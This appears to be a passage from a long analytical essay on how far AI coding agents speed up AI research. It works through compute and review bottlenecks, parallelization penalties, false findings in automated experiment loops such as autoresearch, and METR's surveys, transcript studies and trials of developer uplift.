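Some of the savings would come from catching mistakes. Smaller trial runs already reveal most coding errors in a large run, so there is little chip time to save there. Reinforcement learning has more bugs and would benefit more. One researcher thought the gain could be significant if "bug" also covered experiments that answer the wrong question. In these, the code works, but the team realises only at the end that the result is useless. An hour of thought at the start can save all the chip time such an experiment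 would use.

Stopping experiments early can also save a lot of compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 10 full runs a week. If it stops each run after a fifth of its length unless the results look promising, and a quarter of them do, an idea uses on average 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4 of a full run. The same chips can then test 25 ideas a week. Agents are well suited to watching the runs and deciding which to stop, which was tedious work for people. However, the laboratory will sometimes abandon a method that starts slowly but would have turned out best.

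Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models. The compute needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so halving both cuts it to a quarter. According to the people Forethought interviewed, coding time is usually the main constraint on small experiments, so coding tools help these experiments most. But some methods work only at scale. One interviewee suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, may not have improved GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a laboratory that relied on small tests could have discarded the method.

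Davidson argues more generally that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When a laboratory finds an algorithm that reaches the same ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that more efficient algorithms do not let a laboratory run more of those. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from relatively small runs, at least with the kinds of methods they have been developing.

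The interviewees disagreed about how much better people could get at choosing experiments. One said that many researchers are already very good at it and that noise in the data limits further improvement. Another thought that experiments vary so widely in value that choosing better could make a large difference. Forethought also heard that companies already use their chips very efficiently, particularly for large experiments.

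These opinions were about an imaginary company and came before agents could do much research. Current practice may be going the other way. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, according to Barlark. When an idea took two days to code, a researcher had a reason to think about whether it was worth the time. Now that coding is faster, that reason is weaker, and compute is spent on ideas that a little more thought would have ruled out. Researchers can save compute by using agents to design and monitor experiments, but they can waste it if they use agents mainly to launch more.

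### Reading, reviewing and checking

A company can buy more chips much more easily than it can buy more time for its best researchers to think about results. There is little public data on this from AI laboratories, but there is some from other sciences and software companies.

In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists. Forty-one percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The team recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented.

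If AI speeds up ideas more than tests, the backlog of untested ideas should grow even if scientists aren't testing less. Someone who used to have 10 ideas a month and test 8 may now have 40 and test 12, which lengthens the queue every month but still produces more results. Physical experiments are also a poor guide to machine learning, where the experiments are computer programs. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

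The survey's figures on checking are more relevant. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. At a quarter, checking would reduce the coding tool's saving in the 40-hour example from 24 hours to 18, which is a substantial loss but leaves most of the saving. Codreanu notes that the burden varies greatly between fields. Formal rules are enough to confirm a mathematical proof, but confirming a predicted protein function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Experiments in AI research fall between these. A researcher can see at once whether a score went up, but may need much longer to find out whether it rose for the reason the experiment was meant to test.

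The best measurements of checking come from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They analysed about 300 million work events, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

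After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton found only a small increase in the number of tasks that firms completed and put into use. They could not distinguish this increase from zero, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks had not become larger either, judging by a statistical estimate of how long each would take an engineer.

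Most of the extra code was held up at review, where colleagues read a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The serial part of the job therefore grew in two ways, because there was more code to review and each piece needed more attention. Gustafson's formula assumes that neither happens, and the cautious version of the 40-hour example, with an hour of reading per experiment, allows only for the first. If worse code raised the reading and checking to an hour and a half, each experiment would take 2.1 hours instead of 1.6. The week would then fit 19 experiments instead of 25, and the speedup would fall from 2.5 to 1.9.

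These firms are not research laboratories, and agents have improved since March 2026. Researchers can also throw away most of their code after one use, so reviewing it line by line matters less. But a mistake in an experiment can produce a believable number that misleads a team for weeks, while a mistake in a company's product is often discovered when the product fails.

AI can take over some of the checking, and a laboratory that trusted it fully would remove most of this limit, but Hall's figures suggest that scientists don't yet trust it that far. Until they do, attention limits the gain in labour, and chips then limit how much that gain speeds up progress. Labour in Greenblatt's formula covers the whole job, including the reading. A tool that makes coding five times faster therefore counts as a 2.5-fold gain in labour if each experiment still needs an hour of reading, and a 1.9-fold gain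 if it needs an hour and a half. With the same chips as before, progress then goes about 1.7 or 1.4 times faster. Buying chips in proportion could raise those figures to 2.5 or 1.9, but any further gain would require faster reading.

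## Whether more experiments bring proportionally more insight

Even with unlimited chips and time to read every result, a researcher would usually learn less than five times as much from 50 experiments as from 10. People in the debate over AI research rarely dispute this, but they disagree about whether it lowers the speedup. The answer depends on why the extra experiments are less informative.

Insight grows more slowly than the number of experiments partly because ideas get harder to find. Researchers try the most promising changes early, so later discoveries take more experiments. Another reason is the parallelization penalty, the loss that comes from doing work at the same time instead of in sequence. When two experiments run at the same time, researchers can't use the result of one to design the other, and people working side by side may duplicate each other's work. Of these two causes,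 only the parallelization penalty lowers the speedup.

### Harder discoveries and missed lessons

Suppose a line of research yields discoveries after the 5th, 10th, 20th and 40th experiments, so that each discovery after the first requires doubling the total number of experiments. In the 40-hour example, the researcher runs 10 experiments a week by hand. With the tool, the researcher runs 25 a week, still spending an hour of reading on each.

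| Discovery | Experiments needed | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.5 weeks | 0.2 weeks |
| Second | 10 | 1 week | 0.4 weeks |
| Third | 20 | 2 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| Fourth | 40 | 4 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

With the tool, every discovery comes 2.5 times sooner. Returns fall steeply, but in the same way as without it. The speedup is easy to miss, though. In the first week, the researcher makes three discoveries instead of two, which looks like only a 50 percent gain. The second week brings just one more, so anyone who compared it with the first week without the tool might think the tool had slowed research down.

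The conclusion changes if the researcher has to see the result of one experiment before thinking of the next idea. Suppose every run takes a night, so a working week has five rounds of experiments no matter how fast the coding is. Each experiment has a 20 percent chance of finding the next step forward, and a second success on the same night adds nothing because it finds the same step.

By hand, the researcher runs two experiments a night. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent (1 − 0.8²), which gives 1.8 steps a week. With the tool, the researcher runs five a night, which raises the chance to 67 percent and progress to 3.4 steps a week. Running 2.5 times as many experiments therefore brings 1.9 times the progress. Ten a night would give 4.5 steps, a speedup of 2.5 for five times the experiments. Since the week has only five nights, the speedup is at most 2.8. Amdahl's law applies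 again, with the nights as the serial part.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research is more exposed to this problem than manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge. Many of the calculations in a training run also have to wait for earlier ones, which Trammell calls serial depth. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but finishing each one sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

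### Many workers at once

A common formula for the parallelization penalty is

Effective speed = N^λ,

where N is the number of workers and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If λ is 0.4, which is harsh, 50 workers make progress about as fast as one worker who does everything five times faster (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8). Each doubling of the workforce then adds 32 percent to its speed, and the four simultaneous agents that are now common at OpenAI are worth 1.7 agents.

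The penalty applies to extra workers but not to extra time. In the thought experiment about slow corporations, a λ of 0.4 cuts AutomatedCorp's labour advantage over NormalCorp from 2,500-fold to about 240-fold. Most of the remaining advantage comes from its extra years, which let its staff learn from each result before planning the next experiment.

Some of the penalty comes from duplication. If 100 agents each choose at random from 100 equally attractive ideas, they will try only about 63 of them. If the agents favor the same 10 ideas and make half their choices from those, the number falls to about 48. Copies of one AI model are likely to share such preferences. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies are easy to coordinate, since they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training,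 and developers may learn to make them more varied.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measurement of λ. The team trained a model to work as an organisation, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. Across 12 benchmarks, the organisations scored about as well as a single agent that wrote the same amount of text, and the team estimates that the organisations took about a third as long. If nine agents are three times as fast as one, λ is 0.5.

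Amdahl's formula fits that result equally well, with a serial share of 25 percent, but the two formulas give different predictions for larger teams. For 100 agents, the first predicts a speedup of 10, while Amdahl's predicts 3.9 and stays below 4 however many agents are added. Trammell objects that standard growth models assume something like the first formula, in which every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, regardless of how many there already are. Trammell thinks there is a ceiling at any given time, which depends on the tools for dividing up work and recombining it. Better tools can raise the ceiling, and Trammell counts Anthropic's agent teams among them.

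Letting agents share results can also reduce the penalty. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues gave agents a shared directory and tested them on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team of any size succeeded as often as a group of independent agents four times as large. But Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress, and both conditions are common in research.

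Sharing experience between agents can even make results worse. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents worked on tasks that included making programs for AI chips run faster. Agents that shared experience and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those of independent agents, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than those of agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. Because 33.9 percent is more than 27.5 percent, sharing without roles must have produced a slower program than not sharing in at least one case.

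### The best of many trials

Researchers often try many options and keep only the best. If the options' effects are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best rises much more slowly than the number of trials. It is 1.54 standard deviations above the average for 10 trials, 1.97 for 25 and 2.25 for 50. Going from 10 trials to 50 raises this margin by 46 percent. With 1,000 trials it would be 3.24, about twice the margin for 10.

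Very large effects are extremely rare under a bell curve. Some distributions have fat tails, where huge effects are uncommon but not negligible. If an effect twice as large is only four times as rare, the best of 50 trials is about 2.2 times as large as the best of 10. If it is only 2.8 times as rare, the best of 50 is 2.9 times as large.

| Trials | Best result compared with 10 trials, bell curve | Twice as large, 4 times as rare | Twice as large, 2.8 times as rare |
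|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

For a sweep over learning rates, even the bell curve overstates the gain from more experiments, because there is a best learning rate, and once the grid is fine enough, more points add almost nothing. Fat tails are more plausible for new methods, a few of which have changed the whole field. So a laboratory that uses faster coding to search for new methods should expect a much better return than one that uses it to refine old settings.

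All these figures assume that the laboratory can use only one winner. If it can keep every change that helps, and the gains add up, 50 trials bring five times the total gain of 10, even if their results follow a bell curve. Under the same assumptions about individual experiments, five times the work can therefore bring anywhere from 1.5 to 5 times the gain, depending on whether improvements combine. Whether they combine may be the most important fact about a laboratory's experiments, and it can't be determined by counting them.

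### False findings

A researcher who tests 50 useless changes will probably find one that seems to work. Suppose a change counts as an improvement if chance alone would produce such a good score only 5 percent of the time. If n independent tests involve no real effects at all, then

Chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each independent test has a 5 percent chance of showing a false improvement, the chance of at least one is 40 percent for 10 tests, 72 percent for 25 and 92 percent for 50. On average, 50 such tests produce 2.5 false improvements.

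Running more tests does not by itself make findings less trustworthy. Suppose that one idea in ten works, and that a test detects a working idea 80 percent of the time and wrongly passes a failing one 5 percent of the time. Fifty tests then produce on average 4 real findings and 2.25 false ones, so 36 percent are false. Ten tests produce 0.8 real and 0.45 false, which is the same share. The share rises if the added ideas are worse, as they may be when coding takes little effort. If only one idea in 50 works, 50 tests produce 0.8 real findings and 2.45 false ones, so three-quarters of the findings are false.

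The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of 50 tests has to meet a threshold of 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 percent. But a change then has to beat the old method by 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.6, and keeping an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect takes about 2.5 times as many runs per test. A researcher who already corrected for 10 tests needs only about a third more runs per test to move to 50.

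Confirmation runs often take less compute. The researcher tests every change once at the 5 percent threshold, then repeats only the changes that pass, using new seeds. A useless change must now pass twice by chance, and the probability that at least one of 50 useless changes does so is about 12 percent. If none of the changes works, the repeats add an average of only 2.5 tests to the original 50. But real improvements must also pass twice, which reduces the chance of detecting one from 80 to 64 percent.

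When many changes pass screening, confirming them becomes a large share of the work. *Prime Agent* (2026) tested agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. Each record had to hold as an average over eight seeds. One model, Kimi K3, ran about 90 screening experiments and set 19 validated records. Confirming those records at eight seeds each took 152 runs, well over half of the total if each screening experiment was a single run.

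Luck also inflates the scores of changes that are real improvements. If seed-to-seed noise accounts for half the variation in scores, then on average half the lead of the top-scoring change is luck and will disappear when the researcher repeats the run with a new seed. Using the same test data for hundreds of experiments also inflates the top scores, because some winners will suit that data and no other. New seeds do not correct this, but new test data can.

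### What automated loops have found

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for a fixed time, and checks whether the score has improved. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. At 10 experiments a week, as in the 40-hour example, a person would have needed 70 weeks to run as many.

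The success rate was 2.9 percent, low enough that false findings are a serious worry. At a 5 percent threshold, 700 useless changes would produce about 35 apparent improvements. But Karpathy also applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11 percent faster. adlrocha's *Auto-research* gives the times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 after. Because this was a separate test, the combined gain is good evidence that at least some of the changes helped, though it does not show that all 20 did. According to adlrocha, some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and Karpathy called the results fragile.

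Success rates vary a good deal. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, describes a run on a larger setup in which the agent kept 29 improvements from 276 experiments, or 10.5 percent. Kahn reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data and got a 19 percent improvement from 37 experiments. Lütke's result suggests how much room for improvement an ordinary training setup can have. However, he was posting about a success, and people whose agents find nothing overnight have less reason to post.

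Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than autoresearch, which uses a language model that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. If the critics were right, the extra experiments would be little more than large sweeps, which bring poor returns.

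*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence for Karpathy's side. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments in 27 days to find a model that could detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in performance, and settings within an architecture explained the other 6 percent. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for configurations chosen at random.

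*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) shows how much the gain from running experiments depends on the problem. Its agents ran 1,197 trials across three training challenges, writing the code and repairing failures without human help. They improved the starting recipes by 0.81, 4.59 and 38.7 percent, differences that nobody could have predicted from the number of trials. Part of the largest gain came from a fact about the computer system that let the model train on more text within the same budget.

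### Whether improvements combine

Even if 20 improvements are each real, they may not all work together in one large training run. Two changes may fix the same instability, so the second adds nothing once the first is in place. One change may need the data in a form that another rules out. Or a change may help a small model but not a large one.

Checking whether changes work well together takes many experiments, since twenty changes make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Automated loops avoid most of this work by testing each new change on top of those already accepted, so the final score on the small model reflects any conflicts among them. This method does not show whether an earlier change remains useful, and the full set can still fail on a larger model.

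Karpathy's 20 changes together made the larger model train 11 percent faster, an average of about 0.6 percent each. This does not show whether insight grew in proportion to the number of experiments, because the speedup could have come from 20 small gains that added up fully, or from three good changes and 17 that did nothing. To find out which changes helped, somebody would have to remove each one in turn and repeat every run with enough seeds to detect an effect of about half a percent.

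Some discoveries made on small models also work on larger ones. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, first showed its value in the nanoGPT speedrun and was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But one famous success is weak evidence about the average change, and people who watch the field hear much less about changes that failed to scale.

Small risks also add up in a large run. If each of 20 changes has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious failure at full size, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will. A careful laboratory will therefore test the changes together at several sizes and leave out those whose gains do not justify the risk. That work grows with the number of improvements, and much of it has to be done in sequence. Extra experiments then yield less than the full fivefold gain, though a laboratory that can combine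 even a few improvements does better than one that keeps only the best.

### Why the loops slow down

Nearly every automated loop makes most of its progress early. In Li's experiments, the best score was 0.985 after 50 trials, the same after 100, and 0.990 after 500. The fitted curve is so flat that halving the remaining gap to the best achievable score would take about 550 times as many experiments. Elsewhere, Li gives the best configuration's score as 0.9245, which does not fit these figures, so the curve's shape is more reliable than its level. Li excluded experiments run before the last of four infrastructure bugs was fixed. Fixing those bugs drove most of the progress over the whole 27 days, and finding one helped more than thousands of further trials.

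*Rehearse* (2026) found a similar decline in logs from AutoSOTA, another automated system. In the first two iterations, 70 percent of the agents' changes improved the result, but from the sixth iteration on, only 43 percent did. The average gain from a successful change also fell, from 3.6 to 0.3 percent. If the agents undo every change that fails, the expected gain per attempt drops from about 2.5 percent to 0.13 percent, a twentieth as much.

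These figures describe what happens as a search goes on, and a search that runs twice as fast reaches every point in half the time. So they don't count against the view that more experiments are nearly all gain, though they seem to. Using such curves to argue for a smaller speedup confuses ideas getting harder to find with the parallelization penalty.

The decline may not mean that good ideas are running out. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents make smaller changes as they accumulate a record of past attempts. On a programming contest problem, their edits shrank from around 100 lines to a few. Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled and gave each agent 30 more attempts. Agents that continued as before improved by 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Agents that started afresh with only the best solution so far improved by 4.5 to 9.2 percent, at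 little more than half the cost. At least on this problem, much of the apparent shortage of ideas came from how the agents were working.

Tan and colleagues also compared one agent with four independent agents that shared the same total budget. On average over three runs, the four agents did 10 to 21 percent better on three tasks. They did no better on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model, which is the task closest to AI research. That result seems to favour the sceptics, but each of the four agents had only a quarter of the budget. If they ran side by side at the same pace as the single agent, they matched its result in about a quarter of the time. The comparison still cannot establish a fourfold speedup, because the single agent may have stopped improving long before it used up its budget.

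Trammell proposes a different experiment to measure the parallelization penalty properly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress after a fixed period. They could then see how large a group can get before extra agents start duplicating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

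*AIRA_2* (2026) comes fairly close to testing whether more experiments bring proportionally more insight. It varied the number of subagents and the running time, and fitted a formula in which performance depends on the logarithm of each. The formula matched the results well, and the gains were smooth. But the team required the formula to have diminishing returns in both variables, so the good fit is weaker evidence for diminishing returns than it seems. The performance score also has a maximum of 100, so returns have to diminish near that limit, whether or not research in general works this way.

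### More papers and narrower science

The largest body of evidence on AI and research output concerns published papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six disciplines, including physics, biology and medicine, according to Physics World. Most of that period came before chatbots, so the study is largely about older kinds of machine learning.

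According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.85 times as many citations. But AI adoption is associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics scientists study and a 22 percent fall in their engagement with each other's work.

The figures imply about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so by that measure the extra papers are not worse, although work on a fashionable subject also attracts citations for reasons other than quality. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on their output. The narrowing is small compared with the rise in output, but it is in the direction one would expect if people move towards questions with plenty of data.

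Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied a more recent change, the use of chatbots to draft papers. They examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review, and found that scientists who began using language models produced between 23.7 and 89.3 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. According to the version in the journal Science, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), the team compared adopters with similar non-adopters, before and after adoption. This is much better than simply comparing users with non-users, though people may adopt a tool just when they have more to write up.

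Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing, once associated with better papers, is now associated with worse ones. Readers who relied on polished prose to pick out serious work have lost a useful clue just as the number of papers has risen.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more output can hold back progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by most measures progress stayed constant or slowed. They blame this partly on limited attention. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when the number rises they fall back on well-known work and overlook unusual ideas. They compare faster production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They admit that every measure of progress has flaws, and the slowdown could also have causes unrelated to the number of papers.

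These findings only partly apply to AI laboratories. Academics gain from publishing a paper even if nobody learns from it, because universities count papers when hiring and promoting. A laboratory gains little from an uninformative experiment, and it often finds out within weeks whether a change improves its models. Writing style also matters less, because a training run produces a score before anyone writes about it. The rise in weak papers is therefore poor evidence that laboratories are running a similar proportion of weak experiments.

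The findings on attention and breadth are more relevant. Researchers at a laboratory also have limited time to read, and agents can write persuasive reports on weak results. Laboratories may narrow their work for much the same reason scientists do. Kahn quotes Karpathy's claim that agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". If experiments on such measures are the easiest to add, researchers will tend to add those, and questions without a quick score, such as why a model behaves as it does, will get a smaller share of the work.

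## How the enlarged workload changes estimates of the speedup

METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work range from a slowdown of about a sixth to a thirteenfold gain, and less than a year separates the two. Better tools explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The slowdown comes from a trial in which developers worked on much the same tasks as usual. The thirteenfold gain comes from tasks that people chose to give to a coding agent, including some that nobody would have done by hand.

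The table lists the main estimates for individual workers and the measure of uplift each comes closest to. The last column shows which way added work biases each estimate when it is read as uplift in value.

| Estimate | Times faster | Closest measure | Bias from added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in early 2025 | 0.84 | All three, because the tasks hardly changed | Small |
| Trial begun in August 2025 | 1.04 to 1.22 | Uplift on old tasks | Too low |
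| Survey in early 2026, value questions | 1.4 to 2 | Uplift in value | None, if people answer the question as worded |
| Survey in early 2026, speed question | 3 | Uplift on new tasks | Too high |
| Conversations with Claude | 5 | Uplift on new tasks, assisted work only | Too high |
| Claude Code transcripts | 1.5 to 13 | Uplift on new tasks, assisted work only | Too high |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | 12 | Probably uplift on new tasks | Too high |

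### What people report about speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure speed, METR asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how long they would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

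The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, but it had expected a larger gap and many cases like the academic's website.

Cadillac tasks may be rarer than METR thought. People may also have answered the value questions by thinking about speed, which METR believes is common, and that would shrink the gap without any change in their work. There is some reason to suspect this, because the answers were inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's value should also say that half of that value would have been lost without it, yet the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months because of the parallelization penalty, but it found no clear sign of that.

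The largest claims held up poorly. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know better than most how badly people judge their own speed, though they may have overcorrected.

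Respondents retrospectively put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure is close to the gain that developers in its first trial believed they had. Timing showed that those developers were actually slower with AI. The two groups are different, so this doesn't prove the survey wrong, but the similarity between their estimates does little to support it.

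METR also asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 percent, which is consistent with a large gain. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when a worker produces more. Some respondents offered more than their estimated wage.

The sample was not random. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, though its staff and their contacts were much more likely to. Most respondents worked outside the leading AI companies, and they answered before the strongest models of late 2026 existed. The answers about value are still a better guide to research labour than the threefold speedup, because they at least estimate the right quantity. They are probably somewhat too high for the people who gave them, and possibly too low for a researcher at Anthropic today.

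### Reconstructing the hours from records

Records of agents' work avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember a whole month. In January 2026, METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. METR told the model to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. To measure time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, counting each period once even if the person was directing several agents.

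Dividing the first total by the second gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR reasonably treats these as soft upper limits on each person's productivity gain. A researcher who reads results for an hour and then types one reply adds only ten minutes to the second total, so the calculation can leave out nearly all of the careful reading that the 40-hour example allows for.

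The estimates of how long the work would take by hand are also rough. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, and that most were too high. When several staff members estimated their own speedup at the end of a day, each answer was below the central estimate from that person's transcripts.

One staff member judged that three and a half of eight pull requests were work that would not have happened without AI. This added work made up about 47 percent of the estimated hours by hand. Excluding it does not necessarily cut that person's speedup by 47 percent, because doing so also removes the hours spent on it with AI. If the added work took 47 percent of those hours as well, the speedup stays the same. The speedup falls only if AI sped up the added work more than the rest, which is likely, since large time savings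 make Cadillac tasks attractive. Eight pull requests from one person are too few to show how common such work is.

The person with the largest time saving also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 on active days, not counting subagents. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR thinks running several agents at once may save a lot more time, but warns that the additional tasks may be less valuable.

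METR took the basic method from Anthropic, which had applied it to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken a professional 1.4 hours on average without AI. It also estimated that AI cut this time by about 80 percent, a fivefold speedup. In the most extreme example, people developed a curriculum in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task length on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is respectable, given that Claude saw only a title and a short description. A larger problem is that Anthropic could not observe the time people spent checking and correcting Claude's work after a conversation ended, so it says that its estimates of the savings may be too high. Randomised trials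 have mostly found savings of 14 to 56 percent, and in some cases a loss, though many tested older models.

METR's main criticism concerns the choice of tasks. Transcripts contain only the work that people gave to AI, which is presumably the work it does well. People would not have done some of that work without AI. A researcher who spends half the day coding with a fourfold time saving and the other half in meetings has a total uplift of 2.5, before any discount for code that was not worth writing.

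Anthropic's economy-wide forecast, by Tamkin and McCrory, oddly combines speedups on new tasks with the time shares of old ones. It takes the time savings from what people do with Claude now, but weights them by how much of each occupation's time the task normally takes. The calculation averages the logarithms of the speedups, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. With the 11 percent share and fivefold speedup mentioned earlier, this gives 5^0.11 ≈ 1.19, a gain of about 19 percent. A different elasticity would give a very different gain, and the conversations alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

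### Tasks that go missing from trials

A randomised trial does not require guessing how long a task would have taken by hand, because people do some of the tasks by hand. In METR's first trial, 16 developers listed the tasks they meant to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers were 19 percent slower with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They did not seem to have changed what they worked on, so added work hardly affects this result, but the tools tested are now very out of date.

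The trial also showed why finished work is hard to count. METR had an agent attempt a small set of the same tasks alone. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. A study that counted a task as finished once its code passed the tests would have found a much bigger speedup.

By the time METR began its second trial in August 2025, developers had started to choose their tasks with AI in mind. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI and others declined to take part.

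Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, while the other two each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a speedup of 2. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial covers only 40 hours of work by hand and 36 with AI, a speedup of about 1.1.

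Whether 1.1 is wrong depends on what the developer would have done with the two long tasks before AI. If the developer would have spent 40 hours on them, the uplift on old tasks is 2, and the trial misses nearly all of it. If the developer would have left them undone, the uplift on old tasks is 1.1, and the trial misses only the value of the two extra tasks. METR's developers probably withheld tasks of both kinds. The result is therefore a lower limit, as METR says, but nobody can tell how far it is below the true value.

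Other problems had less effect. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers also wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, so even a single task could grow.

METR has considered several ways to fix its study design. Giving everyone the same task would stop participants from withholding work, but the study could then no longer measure any increase in workload. A better test of Gustafson's case would assign each person to work with or without AI for a period, then compare what they produce. Participants could fill that time with whatever seemed worth doing. METR warns that this design would need more participants to detect the same effect, and that even more AI enthusiasts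 would refuse to join.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether the company's models are improving faster, instead of studying individual workers. A dashboard or a redundant ablation then counts only if it eventually helps produce a better model. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and access to internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

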